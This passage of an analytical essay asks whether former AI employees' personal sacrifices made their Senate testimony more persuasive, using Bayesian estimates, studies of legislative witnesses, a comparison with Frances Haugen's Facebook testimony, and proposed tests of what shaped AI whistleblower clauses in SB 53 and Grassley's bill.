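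A legislator who already trusts a witness learns little from his sacrifice. If she is 95% sure that he is sincere, the sacrifice should make her about 99% sure. Blumenthal, who introduced the four witnesses as people of conscience, probably already trusted them.

None of this is direct evidence of whether the danger is real. To judge that, the legislator also needs to know how often sincerely worried employees turn out to be right. Suppose they are right 20% of the time, and the warnings of insincere employees come true 10% of the time. She would then have put the chance of real danger at 15% before she heard about the equity, and should put it at about 18% afterwards. She has learned much more about the man than about AI. However much he gave up, that evidence alone could not raise her estimate above 20%.

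The calculation changes if the employer imposed the loss. If the company punished sincere and insincere critics equally often, her estimate that the critic is sincere would stay at 50%. But someone who keeps raising a problem is more likely to be fired for it, so a dismissal like Mitchell's may be some evidence of sincerity. If the company fires 4% of sincere critics and 2% of insincere ones, the estimate rises to 67%.

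A loss that never happened can still be evidence of a witness's sincerity, as long as he expected it when he spoke. But a promise to leave employees' equity alone reduces the financial risk of speaking for everyone, including the insincere. If 30% of sincere employees and 20% of insincere ones would speak after such a promise, hearing one speak should raise the estimated chance that he is sincere from 50% to only 60%. Saunders was close to this position by the time he testified.

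### Research on witnesses and legislators

Real legislators may not reason like this, and political scientists have studied what they do with the information people bring them. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and sorts the witnesses into 18 types, mostly by the organisation each one represented.

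They also counted words associated with analysis in the transcripts of House hearings over about twenty years. Government officials and researchers used such words most, and religious groups and unaffiliated citizens least. The difference between officials and these citizens was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The count also doesn't show whether anyone listened to the witnesses.

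This way of sorting witnesses would have hidden what was distinctive about the AI panel, which was that the subcommittee had invited all four witnesses because of jobs or positions they no longer held. Toner and Harris would probably have counted as university witnesses, Mitchell as a corporate one and Saunders as a citizen.

Ban and colleagues found that House committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies to hearings with no bill attached, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on a bill. The researchers attribute this to committees learning about a subject first and building support for a bill later. The September hearing was about AI oversight in general, which suggests its purpose was learning. But Blumenthal and Hawley had already drafted their framework for a law, so they had less reason to look for new analysis than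 a chairman who hadn't yet taken a position.

Lawmakers don't always question experts to get information. Ban, Park and You's *Scientists in Congress*, which uses transcripts from 1997 to 2018, found that members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially on polarised issues. Klobuchar and Blackburn both used part of their time with the AI witnesses to promote their own bills, though they may still have listened to the answers.

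Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues (2015), in *Hearing from all sides*, analysed 2012 telephone interviews with 862 state legislators. About 81% implied that testimony had at least some influence on them or could have, but only 6% said it changed their votes. More often, they said, it made them aware of an issue. When asked what made testimony influential, they most often mentioned the presenter, especially the presenter's credibility and knowledge. Nearly half mentioned the content, such as unbiased information and data, and fewer mentioned personal stories.

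These answers seem to suggest that expertise persuaded legislators more than sacrifice did, but "credible" can mean either knowledgeable or honest. A legislator who trusted a witness because of what he had given up might well have called him credible too. The interviewers wrote down only brief answers, so nobody can now tell which meaning was intended. Legislators may also like to think that facts persuade them more than stories do.

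Former legislators in a smaller study, *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control*, were more willing to admit the influence of personal experience. They said that messages about tobacco worked best when delivered in person by people it had directly affected, especially survivors from their own districts. A survivor's illness is the harm that a tobacco law is meant to prevent, so it is evidence for the law. The threat to Saunders's equity could similarly support an argument for a whistleblower law, but not one for testing AI models.

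Experiments don't rely on what legislators say about themselves. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four, run in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators on pending veterans' bills, and a member of the legislature's staff gave others the same information. Legislators co-sponsored 16.3% of the bills when nobody had briefed them, 13.5% after a briefing assigned to the veteran and 26.7% after one assigned to the staffer. Much of the staffer's advantage came from which bills he happened to discuss, and after the researchers adjusted for this, his effect was about four percentage points. The veteran had no detectable effect, and neither did the professional lobbyists in the other three experiments, who emailed legislators and asked them to post support for education programmes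 on Twitter.

The veteran's strong personal connection to his subject didn't help him persuade legislators. But he stood to benefit from some of the bills, and only 24 legislators were assigned to him, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. He also hadn't risked anything to speak. The result is better evidence that legislators trust their own staff than that they disregard a speaker's personal sacrifice.

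Legislators seem to respond to how hard it is for people to speak out when that shows how much voters care. Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, compared roll-call votes in Congress from 1991 to 1996 with newspaper reports of protests about civil rights and related issues. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than of people who didn't protest, and more likely still when the protesters had few resources. *The Advantage of Disadvantage* argues that this is because protesting is harder for poor groups, so those who do it must care a great deal, and a legislator who ignores them may lose votes. That reasoning doesn't apply easily to former AI researchers. There are too few of them to threaten anyone's seat, and a senator needs to know whether they are right more than how strongly they feel.

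### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager who had worked on the same team as Harris, is a useful comparison because she brought documents. She testified on 5 October 2021 to a Senate Commerce subcommittee that Blumenthal also chaired, with Blackburn as the ranking member. Baker (2021) reports in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen testifies before Senate Commerce Committee* that she had released tens of thousands of pages of internal material.

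Blumenthal praised Haugen more fully than he praised the AI witnesses three years later. The Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), records him thanking her for her "courage and strength". After she said she had come forward at great personal risk, he thanked her for taking that risk and promised to protect her from retaliation. Next TV's *Haugen Hearing* reported that Senator Ed Markey called her a 21st-century American hero.

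But Blumenthal also told her that she was "armed with documents and evidence", and compared the documents to the files showing that tobacco companies had known their products caused cancer. Blackburn read out figures from Facebook's own research, which would have been just as damaging whoever had disclosed them. On Instagram, 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys experienced negative social comparisons, and about half of those girls said beauty-related images were the cause.

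The documents also had an effect before the public knew who had supplied them. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported on what Facebook knew. A week before the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal to Hold Hearing With Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) criticised the company for ignoring its effect on teenagers' mental health, without naming the witness. Two days later, Facebook's head of safety had to answer senators' questions about the research. Blackburn may have known who the whistleblower was, but her criticism didn't depend on the witness's identity.

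After Haugen testified, Facebook pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years and questioned her authority on the subject. That is a fair objection to her opinions, but not to the company's own figures. Facebook's head of safety had tried a more relevant reply at the earlier hearing, saying that the research was "not a bombshell".

Haugen's main request was for outside researchers to have full access to Facebook's data. Blumenthal said he planned to pursue ideas about disclosure, but he and Markey had already introduced a bill to ban addictive features aimed at children. In February 2022, he and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed a version of it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote. Haugen had provided documents, and senators in both parties had responded with praise and anger, yet the bill still had not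 become law after three years. The slow progress of Grassley's AI whistleblower bill is therefore poor evidence that senators disbelieved the AI witnesses.

In the AI case, too, leaked company documents supported the reports about OpenAI's exit agreement, and legislators raised the agreement in letters to Altman. Saunders's claim that employees could have stolen GPT-4 rested mostly on his word, and no senator followed it up. This fits the idea that documents persuade lawmakers more than a witness's personal sacrifice does. But contracts are also easier to legislate about than computer security, and two cases are too few to settle the question.

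### Rival explanations for the AI clauses

Much of the wording of SB 53 and Grassley's bill comes from earlier laws and bills, but copying doesn't explain why SB 1047's whistleblower clause grew so much in July 2024.

Press reports explain the timing better. The expansion of that clause and the three letters to Altman all came within three months of Vox's disclosure of the exit agreement. Vox's report also fits Bauer-Kahan's remark that insiders felt muzzled.

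The press reports still depended on insiders. OpenAI's agreement was secret, so reporters needed leaked papers, or someone who had refused to sign or was willing to break the terms. Kokotajlo's refusal may therefore have helped to get the clauses written by leaving him free to talk, even if no legislator found him more believable because of the sacrifice. Lawmakers' stated reasons would not reveal that effect.

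Arguments most likely reached legislative staff in Sacramento through sponsor groups, since staff reprinted the groups' letters. But SB 53's sponsors changed their argument between April and September 2025, evidently to suit their audience, so their letters are better evidence of what the sponsors thought would persuade legislators than of what actually persuaded them.

Blumenthal and Hawley may also have heard what they expected to hear. Ban and colleagues explain that committee chairs have the final say over most invitations. If the two senators chose witnesses who already agreed with them, the testimony would match their views whether or not they learned anything from it. Such selection probably explains much of the agreement about oversight and liability, which were already in their framework. It explains the attention to whistleblowers less well, because the framework mainly covered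 other things.

Grassley's co-sponsors may have become interested in whistleblowers long before the AI hearing. Three of the six original sponsors of his bill, Klobuchar, Blackburn and Schatz, attended Haugen's testimony in 2021. Of the six, only Hawley questioned the AI witnesses but had not attended Haugen's testimony.

Press reports and earlier laws together explain the clauses reasonably well without the September hearing. The hearing could still have strengthened a senator's support, but the public record seldom shows that kind of influence.

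### Private evidence that could decide between them

Researchers have begun to trace testimony into the text of bills. In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) use a language model to compare a bill before and after a hearing. For each change, the model scores how early a witness raised the idea, how much the witness added and how closely the new text matches. They haven't yet validated the scores, and their trial on a nuclear waste bill lists two different employers for one witness.

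The method wouldn't work well here even if the scores were reliable. No version of Grassley's bill was published before the hearing, so there is no earlier text to compare with a later one. The method also identifies who raised an idea first within a hearing, so it could attribute to Saunders a point that had already appeared in the Right to Warn letter in June.

Lawmakers may also have been persuaded in private conversations that the public record doesn't capture. *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, a study of legislative debates about smoking at work, acknowledges that its public sources couldn't establish cause and effect or show what participants said to each other in private. For the AI clauses, the most useful private evidence would be dated drafts and the messages attached to them.

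| Possible influence | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bills and laws | A first draft with passages copied from them | Staff wrote the main clauses before looking at any model |
| Sponsor groups | Emails in which the groups proposed wording that staff then used | Staff had the same wording before the groups contacted them |
| Press reports | A request for a draft soon after May 2024, with the Vox article attached | A request from before Vox published |
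| Senators' choice of witnesses | Notes of calls in which staff asked what each witness would recommend | Invitations sent before staff knew the witnesses' views |
| The testimony itself | A memo after the hearing that cites it and proposes a change | The same clause in a draft from before 17 September 2024 |
| A witness's sacrifice | A memo urging a senator to trust Saunders because of what he had risked | Staff didn't know that he had risked anything |

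Interviews with staff would help, but people forget how they reached a decision, as Wiener said he had with SB 53's last amendments. An interviewer should therefore ask what prompted a clause before mentioning any witness, because staff may prefer to credit a brave whistleblower than to say they borrowed the text. The interviewer could also ask whether the office would have acted differently if Saunders had lost nothing.

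An experiment could test the effect of sacrifice directly. Researchers could send congressional offices letters containing the same warning from a real whistleblower. Half of the letters, chosen at random, would also describe what he had sacrificed to give it. The researchers would then count how many offices in each group asked to meet him. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that tried to arrange meetings with 191 congressional offices.

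An experiment on 191 offices might be too small. If 20% of offices asked for a meeting without the story and 30% with it, the researchers would probably miss the difference. With all 535 members' offices, they would have roughly a three-in-four chance of finding it.
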